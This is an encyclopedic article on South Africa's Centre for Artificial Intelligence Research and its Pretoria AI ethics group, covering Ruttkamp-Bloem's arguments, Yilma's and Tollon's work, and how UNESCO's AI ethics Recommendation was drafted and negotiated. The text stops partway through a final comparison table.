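# South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research and its AI ethics group

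## How the network is organised and funded

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR) is a South African network of university research groups that study artificial intelligence. Its members work in academic departments, including computer science, statistics and philosophy. The national science department provides most of the network's funding. One of the groups, at the University of Pretoria, works on the ethics of AI. The philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem leads this group and also chaired the experts who drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

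### Origins and growth

Tommie Meyer and Deshen Moodley started CAIR in 2011 as a joint centre of the University of KwaZulu-Natal and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research organisation with a computing institute, Meraka, in Pretoria. Meyer, who headed the CSIR's knowledge representation group, became director, and Moodley, a senior lecturer in computer science at the university, became deputy director. The centre ran a spring school for master's students in September, before its launch in November. The CSIR's launch notice gave the main objective as research in both the theory and applications of AI, accompanied by training through student supervision, advanced courses and exchanges with other universities.

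The founding groups were technical. One established group worked on knowledge representation, which involves writing facts and rules in formal logic so that a program can draw conclusions from them. The other was the Health Enterprise Architecture Laboratory, and newer work ranged from computer vision to optimisation. Meyer hoped to combine the techniques. For example, one program might recognise objects in video footage and turn them into formal statements, and another might reason over those statements to help officials respond to a disaster. The CSIR's notice did not mention ethics.

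Four more universities joined in 2015: Cape Town, North-West, Pretoria and Stellenbosch. According to the University of Pretoria, the CSIR took a coordinating role, and the enlarged network held a launch in May 2016. The network was still at five universities in October 2019, when the University of Cape Town's *SA Forum for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) invited people to register for its first national conference. Langtry (2021) reported in *Assoc Prof Moodley joins ICA on intelligence and artificial intelligence* that CAIR had nine established and two emerging groups at eight universities by June 2021.

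Blade Nzimande, the science minister, gave the latest count in 2025 as nine universities and twelve groups. Hipolito, in *South Africa invests $27M in AI, blockchain research infrastructure*, names the nine as Cape Town, Johannesburg, KwaZulu-Natal, Limpopo, North-West, Pretoria, Sol Plaatje, Stellenbosch and the Western Cape. Two of the groups are recent, one at Sol Plaatje on swarm intelligence (the study of how large numbers of simple agents solve a problem together) and one at Limpopo on speech technologies.

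Other sources give different figures, some of them out of date. Nzimande himself said there were five universities in a speech to an international education forum, *Minister Blade Nzimande: Education World Forum Ministerial Exchange Session*, in wording that nearly matches the University of Pretoria's description of the network. Chiwewe and Marivate counted eight in *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*, citing CAIR's website as of 2024, so the ninth university probably joined after that. TechCabal's *Built for us, by us* still gave eight in December 2025.

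In *Nzimande wants coordinated AI adoption across higher education institutions*, Paoli reports that the minister, Nzimande, said the department's AI projects were being extended to all 26 public universities. Nzimande also warned that AI could deepen the inequality between historically advantaged and disadvantaged institutions, which gives some context for the new groups at Limpopo and Sol Plaatje.

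### What a node does

A node is a university research group that belongs to CAIR, and one university can have several. Pretoria's Department of Statistics has run a node since 2015, with Alta de Waal as its representative. Its task is research and training in data science, within the department and with other faculties. The ethics group is in a different faculty at Pretoria. NITheCS's *Harnessing AI to solve African problems* names Bruce Watson as chair of the CAIR division at Stellenbosch.

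SACAIR, the Southern African Conference for AI Research, is an annual meeting affiliated with CAIR. In SACAIR's *AI at the Edge*, the organisers list nine research fields for the network: machine learning (theory and applications), probabilistic models, computational logic, knowledge representation, computational intelligence, systems that adapt or imitate cognition, cybersecurity, AI for development, and AI ethics and law.

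Hipolito's list differs slightly. It splits machine learning into two fields and leaves out computational intelligence, but ethics appears in both.

The two founders now work at the University of Cape Town, and their groups give an idea of the network's research range. Meyer leads the knowledge representation group. The university's *Professor Tommie Meyer* lists his specialities as belief revision (how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them) and non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Moodley works on adaptive systems and expects future ones to combine this kind of explicit reasoning with machine learning from data. His university home page mentions digital twins, computer models that mirror a physical system, for mining, vehicle manufacturing and finance.

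Both groups belong to the university's Artificial Intelligence Research Unit, which also houses CAIR's directorate. Meyer and Moodley are co-directors of the network. DS-I Africa's *Dr Deshen Moodley* listed Moodley as co-director in 2023, and Mthethwa's *UCT scholars awarded SARChI chairs in ocean modelling and symbolic AI* (2025) listed Meyer. Leadership of the network has therefore shifted towards the university since 2015, when the CSIR coordinated it. The CSIR is still closely linked to CAIR through the programme that now funds both.

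CAIR also takes part in other organisations' projects. When the University of Cape Town launched its African hub on AI safety in September 2025, ITWeb listed CAIR among the networks that would support it through partnerships.

### Who pays

CAIR's main funder is a single government department that has had three names. It was the Department of Science and Technology (DST) when the network expanded in 2015, and the Department of Science and Innovation (DSI) by the time of Langtry's 2021 article. The latest change came in 2024, when ITWeb described a "science, technology and innovation minister" presenting the budget of a department it still called Science and Innovation. The present name, Department of Science, Technology and Innovation (DSTI), was in use by May 2025, and SAnews' *Nzimande proposes a science pact to strengthen SA’s research capabilities* (2026) used it in November 2026.

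The department first funded CAIR under a national plan for research in information and communication technology, the ICT Research, Development and Innovation Roadmap. In 2021 the department started the Foundational Digital Capabilities Research platform, a ten-year programme with the CSIR. According to Chiwewe and Marivate, the platform covers not only AI but also the internet of things, cloud computing, simulation, blockchain and cybersecurity, and quantum computing. The CSIR has shown some of the platform's results in network technology, and its staff have demonstrated equipment that carries internet traffic to rural areas over unused television frequencies.

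The one large spending figure in public discussion is R484 million (a little over $27 million) over four years, which Nzimande gave in answer to a question in Parliament in 2025. According to iAfrica, this money supports both the platform and CAIR, and R98.5 million went to the platform in 2025/26. Hipolito assigns the whole R484 million to the platform and treats CAIR as part of it. On either reading, the money also covers work unrelated to CAIR, and neither account gives CAIR's share.

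R484 million over four years is R121 million a year. If all of it had gone to CAIR and the twelve groups had divided it equally, each would have had about R10 million a year. The real amount must be lower, perhaps much lower, because the platform also funds the CSIR's own projects. In May 2026, Nzimande said that the department had invested R122 million in ICT infrastructure and digital capabilities, including AI (Mzekandaba, 2026, *DSTI expands scope of budget priorities*). The department's total budget for 2026/27 was R10.4 billion. The article gives no separate figures for CAIR or the ethics group.

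Some members also receive other public funding. Meyer and Moodley each hold a chair under the South African Research Chairs Initiative, a competitive scheme of the science department and the National Research Foundation. The university's AI unit or the university itself pays part of the cost. Meyer's chair is in symbolic AI, which represents problems in human-readable logic, and Moodley's is in AI systems. TechCabal describes a network of such chairs as CAIR's unifying goal. When Meyer was appointed, South Africa had 188 active chairs across all subjects.

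### The conference

The groups are far apart in both location and subject, and they meet at an annual conference that CAIR started. In December 2019 CAIR hosted the Forum for Artificial Intelligence Research in Cape Town, and Moodley and Davel (2020), in *Guest Editorial*, introduced a selection of the papers in the *South African Computer Journal*. The Southern African Conference for AI Research (SACAIR) then replaced the forum. According to the bibliography dblp, its first edition, SACAIR 2020, took place in February 2021 at Muldersdrift. The organisers call the conference an affiliate of CAIR but raise money for it separately, and in 2023 they advertised for sponsors (SACAIR, 2023).

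The conference accepted 22 full papers from 66 submissions for its 2023 proceedings, according to Pillay, Jembere and Gerber in *Artificial intelligence research*. The University of the Free State, which is not one of the nine CAIR universities, hosted the 2024 conference, and the University of the Western Cape hosted in 2025. The 2025 programme opened with an "unconference", a student-run day where students could meet sponsors and possible employers, followed by a day of tutorials and three days of papers.

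The SACAIR conference has a track for philosophers and lawyers, Responsible and Ethical AI, alongside those for machine learning, symbolic AI, information systems and interdisciplinary work. According to SACAIR's *Call for Papers* for 2026, this is the only track that takes extended abstracts as well as full papers. Reviewers assess both without knowing the authors' names, but only full papers can appear in the proceedings. Ruttkamp-Bloem has co-chaired the steering committee, and in July 2026 she circulated the second call for that year's conference, which was due to run from 30 November to 4 December.

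### Two departments and two AI bodies

CAIR is easy to confuse with the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa, which the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies set up in 2022. Chiwewe and Marivate place the institute at four universities, in Tshwane, Johannesburg, the Free State and the Western Cape. It focuses on skills and jobs. TechCentral's *SA government to establish artificial intelligence institute* links the original plan to the teaching of robotics and coding in public schools, and AI Expo Africa's *South Africa launches more Artificial Intelligence Hubs* reports a similar aim of introducing students to AI. In his speech to the education forum, Nzimande treated the two as separate bodies, describing the institute as a source of skills for young people looking for work and CAIR as a research network.

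The science department pays for research, while the communications department is responsible for the national AI policy. Nzimande acknowledged this in his July 2025 budget speech, *Minister Blade Nzimande: Science, Technology and Innovation Dept Budget Vote*, when he called the communications department "the lead department in this regard". TechCabal's description of the University of Cape Town as the coordinating hub for national AI strategy is misleading because the university hosts the directorate of a research network, which gives it no authority over policy.

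The science and communications departments' roles in AI overlap somewhat. The science minister's advisory council has written its own AI framework for the research and innovation system, meant to support the communications department's work. In January 2026 the deputy communications minister also visited the CSIR to seek closer cooperation on AI and other technologies, according to Polity's *Deputy Minister Mondli Gungubele on collaboration with CSIR to advance digital transformation* (2026).

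### The ethics group

The ethics group is based in the Department of Philosophy, in the University of Pretoria's Faculty of Humanities. Only the group belongs to the university, not the whole centre, although the university's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* refers to "UP's" Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research.

Ruttkamp-Bloem is professor and head of that department. She came to AI from the philosophy of science, a field in which she still publishes. According to a profile from AIPS, the field's international academy, her doctoral thesis used model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to give a realist account of how scientific theories are built. Her work on AI covers the relations between people and technology, social robots and the ethics of data. Her entry in PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also lists autonomous weapons and whether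 a machine could be a moral agent. She founded a series of symposia, "Artificial Intelligence for Society", under the joint name of CAIR and the university.

CAIR is not a party to the work she does in her other posts. Ruttkamp-Bloem (2026) signed her message about the conference, *2nd CFP Southern African Conference for AI Research SACAIR 2026*, as holder of a UNESCO research chair in AI for community resilience and as chair of COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology. She is also a fellow of the African Institute for Data Science and AI, which the University of Pretoria runs separately from CAIR.

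Other philosophers belong to the group more loosely. Fabio Tollon, who writes on moral responsibility, free will and the ethics of AI, is a research associate of CAIR at Pretoria. Stellenbosch University's Unit for the Ethics of Technology lists his main position as a postdoctoral post at the University of Edinburgh, and he also has a fellowship at the Stellenbosch unit. His articles may therefore list three institutions, and CAIR's name on an article does not show that the network commissioned the work or endorses its conclusions.

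## What the ethics group argues

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that African countries need ethical rules for AI that are dynamic, meaning people can keep revising them as conditions change, and epistemically just, meaning fair to people as sources of knowledge. She says Africans should have a full part in writing these rules. Her main statement of this position is an open-access book chapter from 2023. The position is her own, and other members of the group work on different questions.

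### The case for dynamic rules

Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that AI changes faster than governments can legislate, so the law always seems out of date. She thinks ethics can respond sooner because it is closer to everyday life than international law. In her view, the role of ethics is to warn people of possible harm and show where they need legal protection. She leaves open the older dispute over whether ethics or law should come first.

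Local conditions also change, and they differ greatly between countries. When Ruttkamp-Bloem wrote, internet access ranged from under 5% of the population in one African country to 85% in another. Electricity supply, schooling and political stability vary too. UNESCO calls a country's position on such measures its "AI readiness". Ruttkamp-Bloem adds "AI ethics capital", the knowledge and skills that people who build and use AI bring to ethical questions. Both can rise or fall, so a rule that suits a country today may be too weak, or impossible to apply, a few years later.

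Weak rules also encourage ethics dumping. The European Commission introduced this term, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi applied it to AI in 2019. Ruttkamp-Bloem uses it to describe a technology company moving core operations to a country with weak AI regulation, where it can exploit local workers or take data that local people neither own nor control. Few African states had a national AI strategy at the time, and even fewer had a plan for the social effects of AI. However, she gives no example of a company that moved for this reason, and low wages could attract the same companies.

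She next argues that people fully adopt a technology only if they trust it, and that a country gets the full benefit only from full adoption. She concludes that African governments do not have to choose between pursuing economic gains and protecting vulnerable groups, because they cannot secure the gains without the protection. The claim about trust is probably too strong, since people often use systems they distrust when a bank or an employer gives them no alternative. A weaker claim, that distrust slows adoption, would still give her conclusion some support.

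Ruttkamp-Bloem rejects the idea that African governments have neglected the subject. In a 2021 UNESCO survey, 32 African countries asked for help building skills and institutions for AI, 26 for policy advice and 21 for help with standards.

### Exclusion and harm

The other half of the argument is about who takes part. Ruttkamp-Bloem holds that the "global" debate on AI ethics has more or less excluded Africans and that Western terms dominate it. She describes this as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. Fricker distinguishes two forms:

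- Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker's word too little credit because of prejudice about the speaker's identity.
- Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a social group lacks the concepts it needs to understand or describe its own experience, because society has withheld them.

Ruttkamp-Bloem connects testimonial and hermeneutical injustice to two kinds of harm that the AI researcher Kate Crawford described in a 2017 lecture. An AI system causes allocation harm when it denies a group an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan. It causes representational harm when it reinforces a group's low social standing, for example by repeating a stereotype. Ruttkamp-Bloem proposes that testimonial injustice and representational harm reinforce each other, and that hermeneutical injustice and allocation harm do the same.

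Suppose, for example, that a foreign company's software scores loan applicants in a rural district where many people belong to savings clubs, whose members pay into a common pot and take turns drawing from it. The software treats these irregular payments as a sign of unreliability. Researchers at a local university report the error, but the company's engineers commit testimonial injustice by discounting the report because they have never heard of the university. The software goes on labelling club members as unreliable, which is representational harm, and the label makes the next complaint from the district easier to dismiss.

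The other loop involves education. The applicants cannot explain what has gone wrong, because they have never heard of automated scoring and the company's forms have no category for a savings club. This is hermeneutical injustice, and the refused loans are allocation harm. Some applicants wanted the money for school or university fees, and without that education they are less likely to learn the concepts that would help them challenge the next refusal. Ruttkamp-Bloem thinks this loop is most plausible when the resource at stake is good education.

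She presents the loops as a conjecture and suggests that a study of whole social systems, of the kind Crawford advocates, might confirm them. Researchers could test parts of the idea now by sending engineers identical error reports under African and European affiliations and comparing how seriously the engineers take them. They could also show people a system's stereotyped output and measure whether they then give less credit to members of the stereotyped group. Both effects would have to appear, because a loop needs causation in both directions. Poverty or a shortage of local data could also produce bad software and absence from conferences without any loop.

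Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, also disputes how Ruttkamp-Bloem applies Fricker's categories. Ruttkamp-Bloem says that the exclusion of African academics and practitioners involves both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. Yilma replies that it is testimonial, because the identity of the people excluded drives the exclusion. Yet Yilma also gives barriers to participation in global AI discussions as the best example of hermeneutical injustice, so that article doesn't clearly separate the two forms either. The distinction matters for choosing remedies. Ruttkamp-Bloem recommends inviting African speakers, recognising existing African expertise, building more diverse technical teams and making travel easier for African practitioners. Invitations and recognition address prejudice, while easier travel removes a practical obstacle that would keep people away even if everyone respected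 their work.

### Community, duties and rights

Ruttkamp-Bloem also argues that the content of Western AI ethics may fit poorly in Africa. Many Western writers approach the subject through human rights, which each person holds simply by being human. In much African thought, she says, personhood itself depends on the community, and duties matter at least as much as rights. The best-known example is ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition in which one becomes a person through relations with others.

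African philosophers disagree about how to weigh individual rights against duties to the community. Ruttkamp-Bloem reads Claude Ake as recognising communal duties but no individual rights. Motsamai Molefe accepts rights but ranks duties to others above them. Ruttkamp-Bloem spends most time on Kwame Gyekye, who takes a moderate position and gives the individual and the community equal moral status. Gyekye accepts that individuals have rights, but not that they may use them in ways that damage social values such as peace and solidarity.

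Gyekye also disagrees with the individualist view of the common good. He thinks the common good consists of things that everyone in a community needs, such as peace, dignity and respect. The individualist view treats it as the sum of what is good for each person, but Gyekye thinks nobody could work it out by adding up personal preferences.

The difference could affect a decision about medical data. If a hospital wants to train a diagnostic program on patients' records, someone who starts from individual rights will ask whether each patient has consented. Someone who follows Gyekye will also ask what patients owe to others who might benefit, and what the hospital owes to the community that supplied the records.

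The contrast is less sharp than it may seem. Ruttkamp-Bloem acknowledges that Western communitarians such as Charles Taylor and Michael Sandel also criticise individualism, and that treating Africa as a single whole is risky. She compares the principles common in Western AI guidelines with those of Masakhane, a grassroots network that develops language technology for African languages, and finds considerable overlap. Masakhane's principles include Ubuntu, openness, sustainability and the demand that Africans decide which data represent their communities. She concludes that communities share many values but express and interpret them differently.

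She gave privacy as an example in an interview for *Reflections on AI*, from the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in AI. She said that people in a collectivist tradition will interpret privacy differently from people in an individualist one, but they still understand and respect it.

### What a dynamic system would do

Ruttkamp-Bloem's practical proposals are fairly general. Governments would use readiness and impact assessments to fit rules to local conditions. People from different cultural, economic and age groups would take part at every stage of an AI system's life, from research to disposal. Officials would explain each principle in terms the people affected recognise, and she calls for an agreed protocol for these discussions between cultures. She also suggests a new role for technology ambassadors, the diplomats some states send to deal with large technology companies,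 as interpreters between cultures at negotiations on AI ethics.

In the lending example, a regulator might require an impact assessment before the company launched its software. Club members would explain how their payments work, and the regulator would issue a rule on how lenders may score them. It would then check the results and revise the rule if the software or the clubs changed. Ruttkamp-Bloem does not specify who should make such revisions, how often, or on what evidence. These omissions matter because a company may delay complying with a rule it expects to change, and frequent revision gives lobbyists more opportunities.

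International law limits the whole process. In the interview with TUM IEAI, Ruttkamp-Bloem described AI ethics as soft law, meaning international rules that states adopt but no court can enforce. She accepted that human rights law can sometimes do what ethics cannot, and called ethics a tool for noticing human rights violations early. This limit protects individuals from a government that invokes the community to silence them, but it also weakens her claim about duties. If international human rights law prevails whenever it conflicts with a communal value, communal ethics can change how a rule is worded and how it applies in cases the law leaves open, but not which of the two takes priority.

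In the same interview she divided AI ethics into three questions. The "what" is its principles, and the "how" is the technical work of testing a program for bias or transparency. The "why", which interests her most as a philosopher, is the protection of human agency. She holds that people's ethical entitlements place positive duties on governments and everyone else involved in AI to ensure that the technology does not threaten anyone's ability to attain a life of well-being. Her emphasis on duties is close to Gyekye's.

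### Yilma's objection

Yilma, of the University of Leeds, accepts that non-Western ideas are scarce in AI ethics but doubts that Ubuntu can fill the gap, partly because its principles are unclear. Scholars list values such as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, which are vague and not distinctively African. A 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights lists Ubuntu alongside a "communitarian ethos", as if the two were separate, although Ubuntu is itself communitarian.

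Even if Ubuntu were clearly explained, developers would still have to translate it into design. Yilma points out that a developer who reads that "a person is a person through others" learns nothing about how to build a program. Engineers have methods for designing technology around chosen values, but those methods require values with definite content. Yilma thinks the UNESCO Recommendation's passage on human interconnectedness, which Ruttkamp-Bloem traces partly to Ubuntu, gives developers no guidance on design.

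Yilma also questions whether Ubuntu can represent a continent of 55 countries. Even its advocates place it mainly in southern Africa. Thaddeus Metz, a scholar of African philosophy, defines African ethics by the beliefs of indigenous black peoples, which leaves out the Arab north. In South Africa, the interim constitution of 1993 mentioned Ubuntu, but the current one does not. Yilma adds that city life and industry have replaced the setting in which the tradition developed.

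To see whether governments use such ideas, Yilma examined five national AI strategies. They were the only ones that African governments had published in English at the time. Algeria and Senegal had published theirs only in French, and Ethiopia had reportedly adopted one without publishing it. Yilma found the following:

- **Mauritius (2018).** The drafters wrote almost entirely about economic and social benefits. They called for a code of ethics but did not say who should write it or when, and their models were mainly members of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries.
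- **Egypt (2019).** The strategy has no ethical framework. A charter added in 2023 has five principles, including fairness, accountability and transparency, all of them common in Western guidelines. Its authors presented Egypt as the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD's principles.
- **Ghana (2022).** The drafters planned to review and circulate existing guidelines, including those of the OECD and UNESCO, and proposed no Ghanaian ones.
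- **Benin (2023).** The strategy's key concepts include people, the planet, peace and solidarity, which Yilma considers close to Ubuntu. The drafters did not name Ubuntu or explain how to apply the concepts.
- **Rwanda (2023).** The government promised practical ethical guidelines, which had not appeared when Yilma wrote, and the policy refers to no indigenous ethical system.

Even the trace in Benin is doubtful. Benin's list begins with people, the planet, prosperity and peace, which the drafters may well have taken from headings in the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. Yilma notes that the African Union's continental strategy mentions Ubuntu, but only as a value that future guidelines should respect.

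The survey is good evidence that these governments borrowed their ethics from international bodies. It is weaker evidence about Ubuntu, because none of the five countries is on the southern African mainland, where the tradition is strongest. It also does not explain why the drafters ignored local ideas. Yilma suggests they may have found these ideas too vague, but Ruttkamp-Bloem could reply that one would expect heavy borrowing if African ideas receive too little credit. Yilma also mentions that ministries for digital affairs led most of the drafting, and that teams with no ethicists may have paid little attention to ethics.

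Neither Ruttkamp-Bloem nor her colleagues appear to have published a reply, but her chapter contains a partial answer. Her main claim is that people affected by rules should be able to understand them and help interpret them, which could be true even if Ubuntu were unknown outside southern Africa. She does not propose Ubuntu as a code for the whole continent. The chapter offers less to developers who want instructions. Its most specific principle is Masakhane's on data, which comes from the developers themselves. Yilma's criticism applies most strongly to the end of the chapter, where Ruttkamp-Bloem suggests that Ubuntu could unify a global account of AI ethics.

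The two authors agree more than the dispute suggests, since Yilma also wants Africans to define their own AI ethics and asks for principles specific enough to guide action. Some scholars have tried to develop relational ideas further. Mokoena (2024), in *A holistic ubuntu artificial intelligence ethics approach in South Africa*, draws on African theological ethics to discuss the effects of AI on humanity, spirituality and the environment. Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and applied ethics in the light of a relational moral theory*, discusses practical subjects such as business ethics and biotechnological enhancement. Neither work is a response to Yilma.

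### Tollon on moral responsibility

Fabio Tollon, the group's research associate who works mainly in Edinburgh, studies who is to blame when an AI system causes harm. For example, an autonomous weapon might kill civilians in a way that its makers and commanders could not control or predict. The machine is not the kind of thing one can blame either, so some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible, which they call a responsibility gap.

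In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace the disagreement over such gaps to an older one about what makes someone responsible. One view is that a person is responsible because of facts about that person, such as having had enough control and knowledge, and that blame is appropriate only if those facts hold. The other view, from Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", is that people's practices of blame and resentment make someone responsible. Oimann and Tollon argue that philosophers who disagree about AI often differ on this point without saying so.

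To test the idea, Oimann and Tollon examined how seven authors write about responsibility. They assigned those who rely on terms such as "autonomy" and "control" to the first view, and those who treat responsibility as an evolving social practice to Strawson's. The authors who start from facts about the person disagree about whether the gap exists, while those who start from social practices all reject it. Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether gaps exist. Their method has two weaknesses: followers of Strawson also use words like "control", as they acknowledge, and seven authors are a small sample.

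The article addresses a problem that Ruttkamp-Bloem also faces, though it is not about Africa. If a community's practices determine who is responsible, it is hard to explain how the community could be wrong, for instance if most people began to blame small children as they blame adults. Strawson's followers usually answer that blame must also be fitting, meaning there must be a reason for it beyond its popularity. Ruttkamp-Bloem relies on international law to guard against mistaken local norms.

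Tollon has since moved closer to her subject. He and Sasha Smit wrote a paper, accepted by the journal *Synthese*, on epistemic injustice and how people's attempts to make sense of events break down. He presented this work at the SACAIR conference in December 2025. He and Ruttkamp-Bloem also share about $343,000 in funding for her UNESCO chair in AI for community resilience.

### Ruttkamp-Bloem's recent talks

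In the April 2024 TUM IEAI interview, Ruttkamp-Bloem said that the biggest misconception about AI was that it had reached human level or was very close to it. Her practical concern was that this belief put pressure on companies and universities to adopt AI. Since then, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November 2026, and AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Her doubt that generative AI would transform African education for the better does not depend on how capable the systems are, since her reasons were that many rural children could not use it and others would have no teacher to help them judge its answers.

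Ruttkamp-Bloem's most recent major talk, *AI Ethics as Design for Resistance* (2026), was a keynote at Wageningen University in the Netherlands on 5 November. She gave it at 4TU.Ethics' *International conference on Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times*, where the organisers asked what the ethics of technology means in a period of climate change, authoritarianism and geopolitical tension. One track was on bringing the ethics of technology together with intercultural ethics, the subject of much of her work. The word "resistance" in her title contrasts with the 2023 chapter, in which she placed her hopes in negotiation and mutual understanding between cultures.

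## How UNESCO's Recommendation was written

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of international guidelines, in November 2021. Ruttkamp-Bloem chaired the Ad Hoc Expert Group, the 24 specialists who drafted the text in 2020. She took part as an independent expert, not as a representative of CAIR. Governments then negotiated the draft's wording and made the final decisions.

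### The experts' drafts

In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, asked the Director-General to prepare a recommendation on AI ethics for its next session, two years later. The Director-General appointed the expert group in March 2020, with members from every UNESCO region. Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* reported that the group had a 24-month term. Ruttkamp-Bloem told the outlet that the group leadership's most important task was to reflect every member's contribution.

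The experts worked online because of the pandemic and took about six weeks to write UNESCO's *First version of a draft text of a recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May. UNESCO then held a public consultation from June to August. According to UNESCO's *First draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), more than 800 responses arrived online, over 500 people attended regional meetings, and about 500 joined workshops run by partner organisations. The consultation produced more than 50,000 comments.

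The experts revised the text between August and 7 September. They had little more than a month and over 2,000 comments per expert, so they probably relied heavily on UNESCO's staff to sort the comments.

Wording added in September closely matches Ruttkamp-Bloem's dynamic AI ethics. The opening paragraph of the May draft presented AI ethics as a "holistic framework". The September draft also called the framework "evolving" and described ethics as a "dynamic basis" for judging and guiding AI. Both additions are in the adopted text. The drafts do not show which expert proposed them.

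### The negotiations between governments

Forty-eight member states and two observers sent comments on the September draft by the end of 2020. UNESCO's staff, not the expert group, worked these comments into the text in January and February 2021. States received the revised draft in March, as UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021) records.

A committee of technical and legal experts nominated by governments then met online for a week in April and another in June. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), about 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. The United States attended as an observer because it was not a member at the time.

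The April session covered only a small part of the text, so delegates held three weeks of extra consultations and spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. These consultations could only make proposals. The full committee approved most of the proposed paragraphs one by one in June, and any state could ask to reopen a point.

Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the negotiations. He had some control over procedure. For example, he refused to put an Iranian amendment to the meeting because it had missed the deadline. Ruttkamp-Bloem had narrower powers. She could organise the experts' work in 2020, but in 2021 she could only explain what the experts had meant.

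She did so when some states objected to a paragraph of the preamble on ethics and law, fearing that ethics might replace human rights law. Ruttkamp-Bloem assured them that the experts did not intend this and that ethical reflection could help people understand the issues. Delegates still insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. In the experts' September draft, ethical values could "powerfully shape" law and policy, including where legal norms did not yet exist. In the adopted text, they have a smaller role and can "help develop and implement" measures based on rights.

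Other changes between September 2020 and June 2021 also affected people's rights:

- **Automated decisions.** The experts had written that people have "the right to be aware" when an algorithm informs a decision. Governments agreed to keep privacy as a right but to drop the term here, so people "should be fully informed" instead.
- **Personal data.** The September draft included a right to have personal data erased. The matching paragraph in the final text has no such right.
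- **Discrimination.** The experts' list of protected characteristics included sexual orientation and gender identity. The final list names neither, though it ends with "any other grounds". UNESCO's rapporteur records a long dispute over this list but does not identify who wanted which items removed.

The committee finished on 25 June. According to a UNESCO brochure, 193 member states adopted the Recommendation in November by acclamation, without a counted vote.

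### What the adopted text contains

The text that UNESCO (2021) adopted on 23 November has 141 paragraphs. It contains no single definition of AI, because the drafters expected any definition to go out of date. It starts with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles turn these values into more specific requirements.

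| Principle | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | Use AI only as far as a legitimate aim needs it, and assess the risks |
| Safety and security | Prevent accidents and weaknesses that attackers could exploit |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Share the benefits widely and offer a remedy for biased decisions |
| Sustainability | Keep assessing social, economic and environmental effects |
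| Privacy and data protection | Handle personal data in line with international law |
| Human oversight and determination | Make sure a person or legal entity is always responsible |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI informs a decision, and give reasons if it affects their rights |
| Responsibility and accountability | Make systems open to audit and protect whistle-blowers |
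| Awareness and literacy | Teach the public about AI and data |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance | Involve affected groups and adjust to changes in technology |

The Recommendation then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas. Ruttkamp-Bloem's (2023) slides for a workshop in Italy, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, list them as ethical impact assessment, governance and stewardship, data policy, development and international collaboration, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being.

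Some of these provisions deal with problems that Ruttkamp-Bloem has written about. Under the policy area on the economy, companies from countries with ethical standards for AI should keep to those standards when they export systems to countries without them, which is a direct response to ethics dumping. The preamble also acknowledges, as the May 2020 version did, that low- and middle-income countries have been "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate".

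The best-known provision is a sentence under the principle of proportionality that rules out using AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse accordingly. The sentence was not in this paragraph in September 2020, but it appears in UNESCO's *Draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the version from the last day of negotiations. Either UNESCO's staff or the delegates must have added it, so not all the changes after September weakened the text. However, the sentence uses "should not", and the paragraph defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government could claim that its camera network is too limited to count as mass surveillance.

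The provisions on monitoring are also loose. States should monitor and evaluate their own AI policies "credibly and transparently", using both figures and qualitative evidence. They may want to set up an ethics commission or an observatory to help. UNESCO's constitution requires members to report what they have done about its recommendations, at times the General Conference chooses. The Recommendation adds no deadline and no penalty for a poor report.

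### What soft law can and cannot do

Suppose a government that adopted the Recommendation installs cameras across its capital and uses AI to identify everyone who passes. A resident cannot sue the government for breaking the Recommendation, and UNESCO cannot fine it. But campaigners and opposition politicians can point out that it agreed not to do this. Parliament can also copy the relevant wording into a statute, which the courts could then enforce. Soft law mostly works in these indirect ways, and it works badly where the press and parliament are weak.

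Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis" to make the Recommendation's voluntary status explicit. Several states thought this was already obvious but agreed. Other delegates then cited the voluntary status to defend strong wording. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, replying that the text was not binding and that everyone understood each country's laws would be respected. Delegates gave a similar reason for keeping firm language on the role of business. A binding treaty would probably have had weaker wording, fewer parties, or both.

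### One passage in four versions

Ruttkamp-Bloem has written that the experts included the passage on interconnected societies to bring in Ubuntu and Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism, and so to make the text visibly global. But none of the four versions names these traditions in the passage.

| Version | Name of the value | The "greater whole" to which every human belongs | Aim of solidarity |
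|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Living in harmony | Shrinks when others are diminished | Not mentioned |
| September 2020 | Living in harmony and peace | Shrinks when others are diminished | Consensus with others and harmony with nature |
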